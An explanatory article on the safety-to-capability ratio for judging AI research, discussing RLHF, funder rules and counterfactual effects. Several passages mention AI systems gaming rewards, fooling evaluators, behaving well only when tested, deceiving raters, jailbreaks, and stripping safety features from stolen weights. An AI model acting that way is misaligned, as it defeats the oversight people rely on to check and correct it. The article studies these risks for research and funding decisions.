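# The safety-to-capability ratio: how to define a score for AI research by its relative effect

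## Why research is rated by its relative effect

The safety-to-capability ratio is a proposed score for AI research. It divides how much a piece of work adds to the safety of AI systems by how much it adds to their general capabilities, which are abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction that raise performance across many tasks. People who worry that AI will become more dangerous as it becomes more capable use the idea, mostly in rough verbal form, to choose between projects. They need it because much safety research also adds to capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as safety research and later made chatbots useful enough to sell.

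### One technique, two effects

RLHF trains a system towards outputs that people rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from a problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs a reward function: a formula that scores the system's behaviour. Nobody knows how to write that formula for scrambling an egg, and a crude one tends to produce a system that scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The researchers linked this difficulty to wider fears about AI systems with the wrong objectives. Their way round it was to show people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and ask which was better. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* that predicts the choice:

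$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The reward model's scores work like the Elo ratings of chess players. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then pushes the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

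Five years later OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, which affects how it responds to requests. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike explained that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start on theories of gravity and the Big Bang. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers for the model to imitate and to rank the model's own attempts. They trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train GPT-3 with reinforcement learning.

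The result, InstructGPT, was safer by several measures. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the user supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect, though it showed no significant improvement on bias. It was also a much better product. The contractors preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for outside developers, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. ("Alignment" is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

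ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. People disagree about how much of that growth RLHF explains. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on the technique. In the comments, one reader called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano and others gave more credit to the free chat interface and a stronger underlying model, though Christiano accepted that RLHF had a real but modest effect.

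### From sorting technologies to comparing effects

The case for counting RLHF's effect on capabilities, as well as how much safer it made models, goes back to an argument about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats to humanity's survival, Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that bans on dangerous technologies will be breached. A technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the others. Vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many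 powers have the means to attack with it. Applied to research, the same idea is often called differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than the knowledge that creates the danger.

Bostrom added that a development which advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security, except when a responsible country makes it. On this view, a large contribution to defence can be worth nothing if it comes with an equally large contribution to offence, which we would miss if we asked only whether the research helps safety.

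Take two imaginary projects. The first adds 3 units of safety and 1 of capability; the second adds 6 of each. Judged on safety alone, the second is twice as good. If equal gains cancel, the second achieves nothing, while the first leaves the world 2 units ahead. Their ratios are 3 and 1. (The example assumes that one unit of safety offsets exactly one unit of capability, which is a big assumption.)

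Bostrom was mostly sorting whole technologies, where it is easy to follow the advice by funding a vaccine or delaying a weapon. RLHF is hard to sort this way because people learned from the same experiments how to make a model more truthful and how to make it more saleable, so nobody can speed up one and hold back the other. The remaining option is to compare the size of the two effects and prefer projects that improve safety a lot relative to how much they advance capabilities.

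In the same paper, Bostrom includes superintelligence among the technologies worth developing early, arguing that its dangers will have to be faced at some point anyway and that it could help with the other risks. Anyone who puts capability gains in the denominator as something bad is adding their own premise that faster progress in AI leaves less time to make it safe, and that this outweighs the benefits of faster progress.

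### Who would use the score

A researcher would use the ratio to choose a topic. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, David Krueger (2019) wrote that mainstream safety researchers had nearly reached a consensus that they needn't worry much about advancing capabilities. He thought the best argument for this view was that someone else would probably do the same work within about six months. Krueger mostly agreed, having avoided ambitious capabilities projects himself and then seen other people carry them out soon afterwards. But as far as he knew, nobody had examined the question thoroughly, and he thought the view could plausibly come from groupthink and from researchers' wish to carry on with their work. He suggested that one to four people study it, perhaps for 6 to 24 months if early work looked promising, and write practical guidelines to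 help researchers judge when to be concerned about capability effects, how serious the concern is, and whether to drop a project or change how they publish it. Krueger didn't offer a formula, but such guidelines need some way to weigh safety effects against capability effects, and a ratio is an obvious candidate.

A funder would use the ratio to choose between grants. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments, international organisations and philanthropic foundations to favour the alignment work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it increases usefulness. The main reason it gives is that companies already pay for usefulness, rather than that usefulness is harmful. Customers notice a more useful product and the company keeps much of the revenue, whereas a lower risk of catastrophe is hard to measure and mostly benefits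 everyone else. Public money spent on usefulness may therefore only replace company money.

Their second reason is closer to Bostrom's. A more useful system earns more money for the next, larger training run, and it can also help with research on its successor. Sometimes an insight also leaks directly into capabilities work. One project let models handle longer texts, and its developers said they could not have done it without inspiration from interpretability, the study of how a trained network works inside. Guest and colleagues, who mention this example, suspect that such leaks matter little on the margin because so many people already work on capabilities full time.

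The advice ranks projects but sets no minimum ratio. Guest and colleagues point out that a funder with a lot of money will run out of projects with the best ratios and should then move on to less favourable ones. Projects are also hard to rank. They list candidates for a high ratio, such as training systems not to seek power and detecting when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way, but acknowledge that some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples.

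A laboratory often makes its decision later, when it already has a result and must choose who should see it. Guest and colleagues suggest that some findings that advance both safety and capabilities could be shared only with people working on safeguards. If that works, it improves the ratio without changing the research, because the safety gain remains and fewer people can use the finding to build stronger systems. But outsiders can then neither check the finding nor build on it, so Guest and colleagues expect the strategy to be inappropriate in many cases.

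### Chronology

The idea has moved from blog posts and papers into funding rules, and it has changed shape on the way.

- **2015.** The first explicit ratio appears, under the name "friendliness ratio".
- **2019.** Krueger calls for guidelines.
- **2022.** OpenAI puts RLHF into its commercial models. The same year Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika propose judging safety research by its side effects on general capabilities.
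- **February 2023.** National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, excludes proposals that increase safety mainly as a downstream effect of better scores on standard tasks.
- **December 2023.** Guest and colleagues publish their advice to public funders.
- **2025.** The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, finishes SafeBench, a competition for new safety tests whose rules told entrants to keep safety and capabilities clearly apart. According to Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, eight winners out of nearly a hundred entries shared $250,000.
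- **2026.** The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, opens a fund for research on the safety of AI agents that belong to different owners and interact with one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names the partners.

The last of these funders, the Cooperative AI Foundation, comes closest to the original idea. Its standing policy is to support progress on abilities that help agents cooperate *relative to* progress on abilities that are equally useful for deception or threats. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* turns this into a rule for applicants on multi-agent safety that a project is out of scope "regardless of framing" if it mainly improves task performance and its safety analysis is secondary or added afterwards.

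The National Science Foundation's clause covers only how a project improves safety. It rules out a proposal to make a system safer by making it more accurate. It could still allow a proposal for tools that inspect a model's internals, even if the tools turned out to help the builders of stronger models more than anyone else. In that case, the project would score poorly on a safety-to-capability ratio.

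Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million, used a different test. For work on inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where the model competently pursues a bad goal. It excluded mere blunders because it expected them to disappear as models improved. This tests whether the safety gain would have come anyway, but doesn't consider the research's effect on capabilities. Some funders have no such test. Thinking Machines, an AI company, lists relevance, feasibility, validity of measurement and simplicity as the criteria for its *Safety Research Grants*.

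These rules are filters stated in words, and none requires an applicant to give a number. Two reasonable reviewers could apply the same rule and disagree.

### What a definition has to settle

Turning the filters into an actual ratio means answering four questions, and RLHF shows that each of them can change the result.

Whether InstructGPT advanced capability depends on how capability is measured. It was a large advance if capability means how much people like the answers, but Ouyang and colleagues at first saw losses on several academic language tests, which they later reduced by changing the training. OpenAI described RLHF as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and it is not obvious that unlocking an ability should count the same as creating one. The effect on safety is also hard to score because, as OpenAI warned, a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse.

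The rating also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the research. Christiano argued that other people would have had more reason to develop RLHF as its commercial value grew. If so, his team deserves blame only for making RLHF arrive sooner, and its credit for safety is limited in the same way.

The same experiment can give a ratio above or below 1, depending on the units. Suppose, for illustration, that InstructGPT's safety gain is its drop in made-up content, from 41% to 21%, and its capability gain is the 35 points by which an 85% preference exceeds an even split. The drop is 20 percentage points, which gives a ratio of about 0.6, but it is also a 49% reduction, which gives a ratio of 1.4.

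Finally, the score depends on the period it covers. A short period favors RLHF because it excludes the stronger models that revenue from a better chatbot pays for years later. A long period could also lower RLHF's measured safety benefit because, as Open Philanthropy warned, sufficiently capable systems could subvert the technique by gaming the reward or deceiving the people who rate them. But RLHF may turn out to be most valuable as a component of later, better methods, and a short period would exclude that benefit too.

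## What counts as a capability gain and what as a safety gain

People who use the safety-to-capability ratio mean at least four different things by "capability". Some research counts as a capability gain in one sense but not in another, so two reviewers who agree about everything a project did can still disagree about its ratio. Most people in the debate want roughly the same thing from "safety", a lower chance of disaster, but they can usually only measure something else in its place.

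### Four meanings of capability

*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, gives the most explicit definition of capabilities. One of its three "pillars" is that safety research should avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety. Hendrycks and Woodside count only general capabilities, and their examples are prediction, classification, state estimation (working out the condition of something from incomplete observations), efficiency, scalability, generation, data compression, executing clear instructions, helpfulness, informativeness, reasoning, planning, researching, optimisation, supervised and self-supervised learning, sequential decision making, recursive self-improvement, open-ended goals and access to the internet. They exclude specialised applications such as climate modelling.

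The list includes both abilities, such as planning, and things a developer grants, such as internet access, but each item helps with a very wide range of tasks. Helpfulness and executing instructions are also on the list, and RLHF improved both in InstructGPT. By this definition, InstructGPT was a capability advance even if the model learned no new facts or skills.

A stricter definition would measure only the pretrained model, so those gains from RLHF would not count as capability gains. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, as the step that creates a system's abilities. He sees later training, including reinforcement learning, as drawing out abilities the model already has. He proposes tracking general intelligence by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next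 piece of text (lower is better).

Counting only a lower pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) as a capability gain seems too strict. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Kaplan's figures appear in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 is at 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a broad index of capabilities that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that this measure also shows little difference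 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses some advances, and lists step-by-step reasoning as one. For someone worried about what AI systems might do, it hardly matters whether training created an ability or unlocked it. An unlocked ability should therefore count as a capability gain, at least when people could not easily have unlocked it another way.

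The second meaning of capability is usefulness, or commercial value. This is the easiest meaning to observe because customers pay for usefulness, but it is also very broad. If an auditor certifies a medical AI system and hospitals start buying it, the system has become more valuable, although nothing inside it has changed.

Capability can also mean how well people can get what they want from a system. Imagine a cleaning robot that scrubs floors perfectly but now and then injures a child. It has all the abilities that its job requires, and nobody can use it. Research that makes it safe around children adds no new skill, but it gives the owner a working cleaner. In this sense alignment is itself a capability, and the ratio stops being informative. If a project adds *s* units of alignment and *c* units of other ability, and alignment counts on both sides, the ratio becomes

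$$\frac{s}{s+c}$$

which can never be above 1, however good the project is.

This third meaning also raises the question of whose wishes count. Guest and colleagues define alignment by the developer's intentions, which usually overlap with the user's, but not always. They describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4 with one round of RLHF to make it as helpful as possible and then another to make it more harmless. A tester who had access to the model between the two rounds played the part of a radical who wanted to slow down AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, with names and reasons. It was excellent at giving users what they asked for. (OpenAI did not release this version, and nobody suggests that it meant to.)

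The last meaning is much narrower. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* singles out the ability to do AI research and development, including chip design, as the most worrying capability, because progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could fully automate this work. People would then have little time to react between having systems they can easily control and having systems they may not be able to control, and a small lead over rivals could become a decisive one. Forethought would restrict very large training runs that aim at this ability, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens, and leave most other AI development alone.

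Forethought wants more AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education, because these could help people cope with fast change. Hendrycks and Woodside's list counts prediction and planning as capabilities, which puts them in the denominator of the ratio, but under Forethought's approach a better forecasting system might belong in the numerator.

Some evidence suggests that research ability deserves special treatment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself. But it is hard to say where this ability begins. A reader of Forethought's article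 asked how anyone would draw a bright line around it, and I expect most of the skills involved (coding, reasoning, planning experiments) to be useful in many other jobs.

Anthropic now applies a version of this distinction to its own work. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, Anthropic's researchers wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before they use it to help build stronger ones, but they can use it for safety, security and alignment work during that time. The commentary objects that Anthropic itself decides which work belongs in each category. The rule also sorts projects by their aim, whereas a ratio is supposed to compare their effects, and a project that aims at safety can still teach people how to build a stronger model.

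### The argument over commercial value

Christiano and Hendrycks disagreed about the first two meanings in an online exchange. Christiano thought people were using "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term, and called this a really fuzzy definition. Unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any research that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable. So does research that stops systems from confidently stating falsehoods. If safety researchers avoided all such work, they would avoid many of today's problems, and Christiano expected much of the progress on safety to come from solving those.

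Hendrycks replied that he did not equate general capabilities with commercial value. In computer vision, for example, he would look at accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, because it correlates strongly with performance on many other tasks. Research on robustness to deliberate attacks tends to lower that accuracy, so he didn't count it as a capability gain, even if it has commercial value.

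Hendrycks accepted that safety makes AI systems easier to sell, so safer systems could bring dangerous ones closer even without a gain in general capabilities. But he thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. He also thought that worrying about every such effect would rule out too much. Talking about the dangers of AI also draws attention and investment to AI, but few people conclude that safety researchers should stop talking about them.

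An advantage of Hendrycks's definition is that researchers can test it, and a field can move from one side of the ratio to the other if the result changes. He said that if robustness research ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should move on to something else.

Christiano's objection is a strong argument against defining capability as commercial value, but a weaker one against counting commercial value at all, because revenue pays for stronger models. A sensible compromise is to put general capabilities in the denominator and count usefulness only to the extent that it later increases them. This also avoids counting the same effect twice, first as a more valuable product and then as the stronger model that its revenue paid for.

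### The same cases under each meaning

Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and class only the last two as safety goals. Accuracy, which they class as a capability goal, means having correct beliefs about the world. Calibration means reporting those beliefs with the right amount of confidence, and honesty means reporting them as the system represents them internally. They point out that a system that sought the truth as hard as possible would be a general research tool, and that people would probably use it for capabilities research.

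Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and always states 90% confidence. An accuracy project teaches it more facts, and it now gets 80 right. A calibration project leaves it at 60 right but gets it to state 60% confidence. In an honesty project, researchers find that on 10 of the questions it gets wrong, the model internally represents the right answer but outputs what the user seems to want to hear. After they train it to stop doing this, it gets 70 right.

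A test that only counts correct answers would treat the honesty project as half of an accuracy project, although the model has learned nothing new about the world. Calibration can look like a capability too. A standard way to score a forecast is to take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is also how pretraining loss works. For the model with 60 right answers, the average score before and after the calibration project is

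$$-(0.6\ln 0.9 + 0.4\ln 0.1) \approx 0.98 \qquad -(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 0.67$$

Lower is better, so the model now predicts its own correctness considerably better, and prediction is the first item on Hendrycks and Woodside's list. The three-way split is still useful, but its three quantities aren't fully separate.

Preference learning, which includes RLHF, is meant to help systems understand what people mean as well as what they literally say. Hendrycks and Woodside are sceptical of it because people prefer smarter models, especially when they rate usefulness. Companies had been collecting similar comparisons for years to improve translation, advertising and search. Hendrycks and Woodside would rather teach models about human values such as wellbeing, fairness and keeping promises, since these contain less information about how to do tasks well. They warn that even this work could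 improve general capabilities, because a researcher could try to model consequentialist ethics by building a better general predictor of consequences.

RLHF counts on both sides of the ratio because the reward model's score rises whether raters like an answer for being cleverer or for being safer, so training pushes towards both. The balance depends heavily on what researchers ask raters to reward. Guest and colleagues note that researchers have used RLHF to make models better at summarising text and also to make them more likely to decline harmful requests. A single ratio for RLHF averages over these very different uses, so rating each use separately would be more informative.

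This is also true of techniques other than RLHF. Guest and colleagues give the example of debate, a proposal for teaching AI systems complicated human goals. The paper that introduced debate presented it as a safety technique and also described how it could improve accuracy at classifying images.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to resist inputs designed to make it fail, such as a subtly altered photograph or a "jailbreak" prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its rules. According to Hendrycks, it adds nothing to general capabilities, but according to Christiano, it adds commercial value. If capability means giving users what they want, whether robustness counts as a capability gain depends on the user. It makes a model less useful to a jailbreaker but more useful to a company whose assistant reads emails from strangers, since those emails could contain such inputs.

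The table shows how each case counts under each of the four meanings. The entries for general capabilities follow Hendrycks and Woodside, and those for the commercial value of honesty and robustness follow Christiano. The other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Research on | General capabilities | Commercial value | Giving users what they want | Automating AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
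| Accuracy | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain, if it covers technical subjects |
| Calibration | No gain | Gain | Gain | Small gain |
| Honesty | No gain | Gain | Gain | Unclear |
| Preferences about task quality | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain, if the tasks include coding or research |
| Adversarial robustness | No gain, sometimes a loss | Gain | Gain for most users, loss for attackers | Little direct effect |

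Accuracy and preference learning count as capability gains under almost every definition. Calibration, honesty and robustness add almost no capability under the first definition but a substantial amount under the next two. People recommend these three topics, among others, for their good ratio, so that recommendation depends heavily on the definition.

### Four channels from alignment to capability

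Research that does not improve general capabilities at publication can still speed up their development later. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this could happen.

The most direct way alignment research can add to capabilities is by making existing systems more useful. A successful product brings in revenue, helps with research on the next system, and can draw in competitors. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT and shifted its focus towards AI products. Lowering risk has a similar effect, since a developer will deploy a safer system in more places. Some governments were also considering requiring AI systems to explain their decisions in certain settings, and interpretability research could make it easier to comply and therefore to deploy.

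Alignment research can also produce insights that help people build stronger systems. Interpretability is the usual example. Christiano thought its effect on capabilities was often far from zero, but Hendrycks could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of it.

A researcher who wants funding for capabilities work can describe the project as alignment, and funders will struggle to object because reasonable people disagree about how to classify many projects. Both kinds of work also need the same computing power and expertise. Guest and colleagues think the danger is greatest in large programmes with broad or vague definitions of safety, and they have some concerns about loosely specified proposals for a "Manhattan project" or a "CERN" for AI safety.

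Finally, warnings about powerful AI may persuade people to build it. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded at least partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. Guest and colleagues suspect that further warnings add little to this effect, because the potential power of AI already gets so much attention.

These effects don't all belong in the same calculation. Usefulness and technical insights come from a particular result, so it makes sense to include them in the project's ratio. Diverted money is mostly a fault in how a funder selects projects. A funder should include it when comparing whole programmes, but it would be odd to mark down an honest interpretability paper because someone else misdescribed their work in a grant application. The effect of warnings depends on how people talk about the research, and researchers could publicise the same experiment widely or not at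 all.

### Why a better safety score is not yet less risk

On the other side of the ratio, the quantity that matters is expected harm. For one AI system and one kind of catastrophe, a simple version is

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{deployment}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{deployment}) \times \text{damage}$$

A safety gain is a fall in this product after everyone has reacted to the research. The catastrophe could be an accident, where the system does something nobody intended, or deliberate misuse. Most safety tests measure only the middle term, and only indirectly, by recording how often a system misbehaves under test conditions.

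*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that researchers define and measure AI safety inconsistently, and that it is unclear how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities. A more capable model may score better on a safety benchmark simply because it understands the questions better.

Such scores are hard to interpret. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The drop may not mean that larger models are safer. Kaplan warned that the models are also becoming more aware of when they are being evaluated, so a model could behave well in tests and worse elsewhere. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as pretraining improves, and the main current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable.

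Even perfect measurement would not settle how to classify some improvements, because they reduce one risk and increase another. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by mistake, for example by misreading a military situation or crashing a car, but it also has more power to cause harm on purpose. People who mostly worry about mistakes will count better understanding as a safety gain, while people who mostly worry about systems with bad goals will count it as a capability gain.

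### Alignment for products and for stronger systems

One criticism of RLHF is that its safety-to-capability ratio is too low, even though it is a real alignment technique. On this view, RLHF helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a chatbot, but much less with the alignment that would stop a far more capable system from killing everyone. Suppose a technique adds 8 units of alignment for today's products, 1 unit for future systems, and 4 units of capability. Its ratio is 2 if only product alignment counts as safety, and 0.25 if only the alignment of future systems does.

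How much the difference matters depends on how AI systems fail. If failures get gradually worse as systems become more powerful, partial alignment reduces the damage at every stage, and practice aligning current products probably helps with later ones. If systems look safe until some threshold and then fail catastrophically, product alignment may do little to reduce the final risk while making the intermediate systems profitable. Nobody knows which is right, and a reviewer's guess can easily change the ratio more than any measurement does.

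Researchers can at least say which kind of gain they are claiming. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders expect researchers to describe which hazards their work addresses and whether they think it will still work in more capable systems. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2023 by introducing the word "superalignment" for the alignment of very capable systems.

### How a safety gain can raise the risk

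Guest and colleagues also describe three problems that could make alignment work increase large-scale risk, apart from its effect on capabilities. Each could make the numerator of the ratio negative.

The first is a false sense of security. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, which fooled the human evaluators into thinking it had succeeded. A developer who makes a similar mistake about alignment may deploy a system that better-informed people would have held back. A more worrying version is a system that deliberately behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards. Developers can also overestimate their defences against misuse, and people regularly find new jailbreaks that show this.

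A technique can create false confidence even when it works. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was blatantly misaligned on its release in 2023, and Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to improve it. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't. The episode did little harm and made more people aware of alignment problems, whereas a well-behaved Bing might have reassured them about future systems, for which RLHF may not be enough. This argument is speculative, and it would be a weak basis for recommending that companies release worse chatbots. But it shows that a technique's effect on risk includes its effect on what people believe.

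The risk of false confidence is higher when companies do safety work mainly for show, known as "safety-washing". Such work can improve a developer's reputation, help it avoid regulation, or be cheaper than work that reduces risk. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to change or withdraw a system after release.

The "dangerous valley" problem can arise even if no one is mistaken. For example, deploying a system might bring society benefits worth 20, of which the developer gets 10, while a catastrophe would do harm worth 1,000, of which the developer bears 100. The developer gains from deployment if the chance of catastrophe is below 10/100, or 10%, but society gains only if it is below 20/1,000, or 2%. The valley is the range between 2% and 10%, where the developer gains from deployment but society loses.

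Now suppose that research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. At 15% the developer would have kept the system back, and society would have neither gained nor lost. At 5% the developer deploys it, and the expected result for society is

$$20 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -30$$

The research cut the system's risk from 15% to 5% but left society worse off. If it had cut the risk to 1%, society would have gained 10. If the developer had been reckless enough to deploy at 15% anyway, the cut to 5% would have improved society's position by 100, from −130 to −30. The same technical result can therefore be harmful or very valuable, depending on how much risk the developer would tolerate.

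Policy can therefore change a research project's ratio. A regulator that blocked deployment above a 2% risk would remove the valley. Guest and colleagues also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would give away part of any extremely large profits. In the example, a developer that had to give away 6 of its 10 would deploy only below a 4% risk, so it would hold back the system with a 5% risk.

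The "bad principal" problem arises when the person or organisation an AI system is aligned with (its principal) wants to do harm. Better alignment then helps them do it. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more helpful to the government and less likely to backfire on it. When the threat comes from a company's customers instead, alignment with the company makes misuse less likely. That protection can be lost if the model is stolen, because the thief then controls it. Guest and colleagues cite evidence that someone with a copy of a language model's weights could largely strip out its safety features for a few hundred dollars on consumer hardware.

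In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ball and Hackemann (2026) make a more detailed case that this is already happening, at least with censorship. They argue that alignment methods can be used for any purpose, and that whoever chooses the values decides whether the result is safety or oppression. The technique that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

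Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which developers can shape a model. Before training, developers can filter the data, which takes a lot of money and expertise but fundamentally changes what the model knows. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that Chinese companies use keyword lists to remove material that violates "core socialist values". After pretraining, developers can use RLHF or written principles to change how the model responds. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once the model is finished, developers can add hidden instructions or filters, which is cheap and easy but superficial.

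The examples come from the United States as well as China. They include pressure from the Trump administration on American companies, and Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers from the Grok chatbot that he disagreed with. Filtered data can also affect models whose developers never intended to censor anything. Some Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in it has already passed through government control.

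This is good evidence that people use alignment methods for censorship. It is weaker evidence about how much new alignment research adds, since keyword lists are old and filters on finished models need little expertise. New research probably contributes most clearly through robustness. Ball and Hackemann point out that changes made after pretraining are fairly shallow, and that users can get round them with known attacks. Research that fixes this weakness would protect political refusals just as well as refusals to help make bombs.

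Ball and Hackemann consider alignment research necessary for preventing serious harm. They ask researchers to consider deliberate misuse, and they recommend competition between models, better auditing and public education. Censorship is hard to place in the ratio because it isn't a general capability and so doesn't belong in the denominator. A reviewer who cares about it has to subtract it from the safety gain. One who defines safety as avoiding catastrophe may leave it out, unless the censorship helps a government make its power permanent.

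## Effects compared with what would have happened anyway

Reviewers who agree on what counts as safety and capability can still measure a project's effects in two ways. The absolute effect is what the work adds. The counterfactual effect is the difference between the world with the research and the world without it, where someone else might have done similar work a little later. A paper with a method for training models to plan better has a large absolute effect on capability. If another group was going to publish the same method a month later, the paper's counterfactual effect is that models plan better a month sooner.

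The two measures can rank the same projects in opposite orders. Suppose project A finds a way to detect hidden goals in a trained model and incidentally discovers how to make training cheaper. It adds 4 units of safety and 4 of capability, so its absolute ratio is 1. Project B makes chatbots more reliable, which adds 6 units of safety and 2 of capability, so its absolute ratio is 3.

Many companies want cheaper training, so somebody else would find A's trick within six months. Nobody else is looking for hidden goals, and that result would take another five years. Both of B's effects come from one method, which some company would invent a year later. The table multiplies each effect by the number of years the project brings it forward.

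| Project | Absolute ratio | Safety gain × years | Capability gain × years | Counterfactual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 |

A now comes out well ahead. In general, if a project adds *s* units of safety *T<sub>s</sub>* years early and *c* units of capability *T<sub>c</sub>* years early,

$$\text{counterfactual ratio} = \frac{s}{c} \times \frac{T_s}{T_c}$$

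This assumes that a unit is worth the same every year and that the project stops mattering once others catch up. B's ratio doesn't change, because both of its effects would have arrived together a year later. So the fact that someone else would have done the work anyway improves a project's ratio only if others would have taken longer to supply the safety than the capability.

There is some reason to expect that others would take longer to reach a safety result than a capability result. Guest and colleagues argue that competition gives each developer a reason to underspend on reducing large-scale risks. But any estimate of how much time others would need is a guess. Krueger mentioned six months in 2019, and AI systems now help with research at the leading companies, so rivals may reach a capability result sooner. Safety results will speed up as much only if people use the same systems to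 look for them.

### Why by-products might be small

In his online exchange with Hendrycks, Christiano estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He started from a guess that 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%. Extra researchers often duplicate each other's work or pick up less promising ideas, and progress also depends heavily on computing power, which they don't bring with them. Safety researchers would add even less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

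The 3% figure fits a simple formula, though Christiano didn't use one, in which the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers *N* raised to some power:

$$\text{speed} \propto N^{\alpha}, \qquad 1.1^{\alpha} = 1.03 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha \approx 0.31$$

With this exponent, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about 24%. The figure falls from 3% to under 1% only if the average safety researcher contributes less than a third as much to capabilities as someone who works on them full time, which seems plausible. A 1% speed-up that lasts a year brings later developments forward by less than four days.

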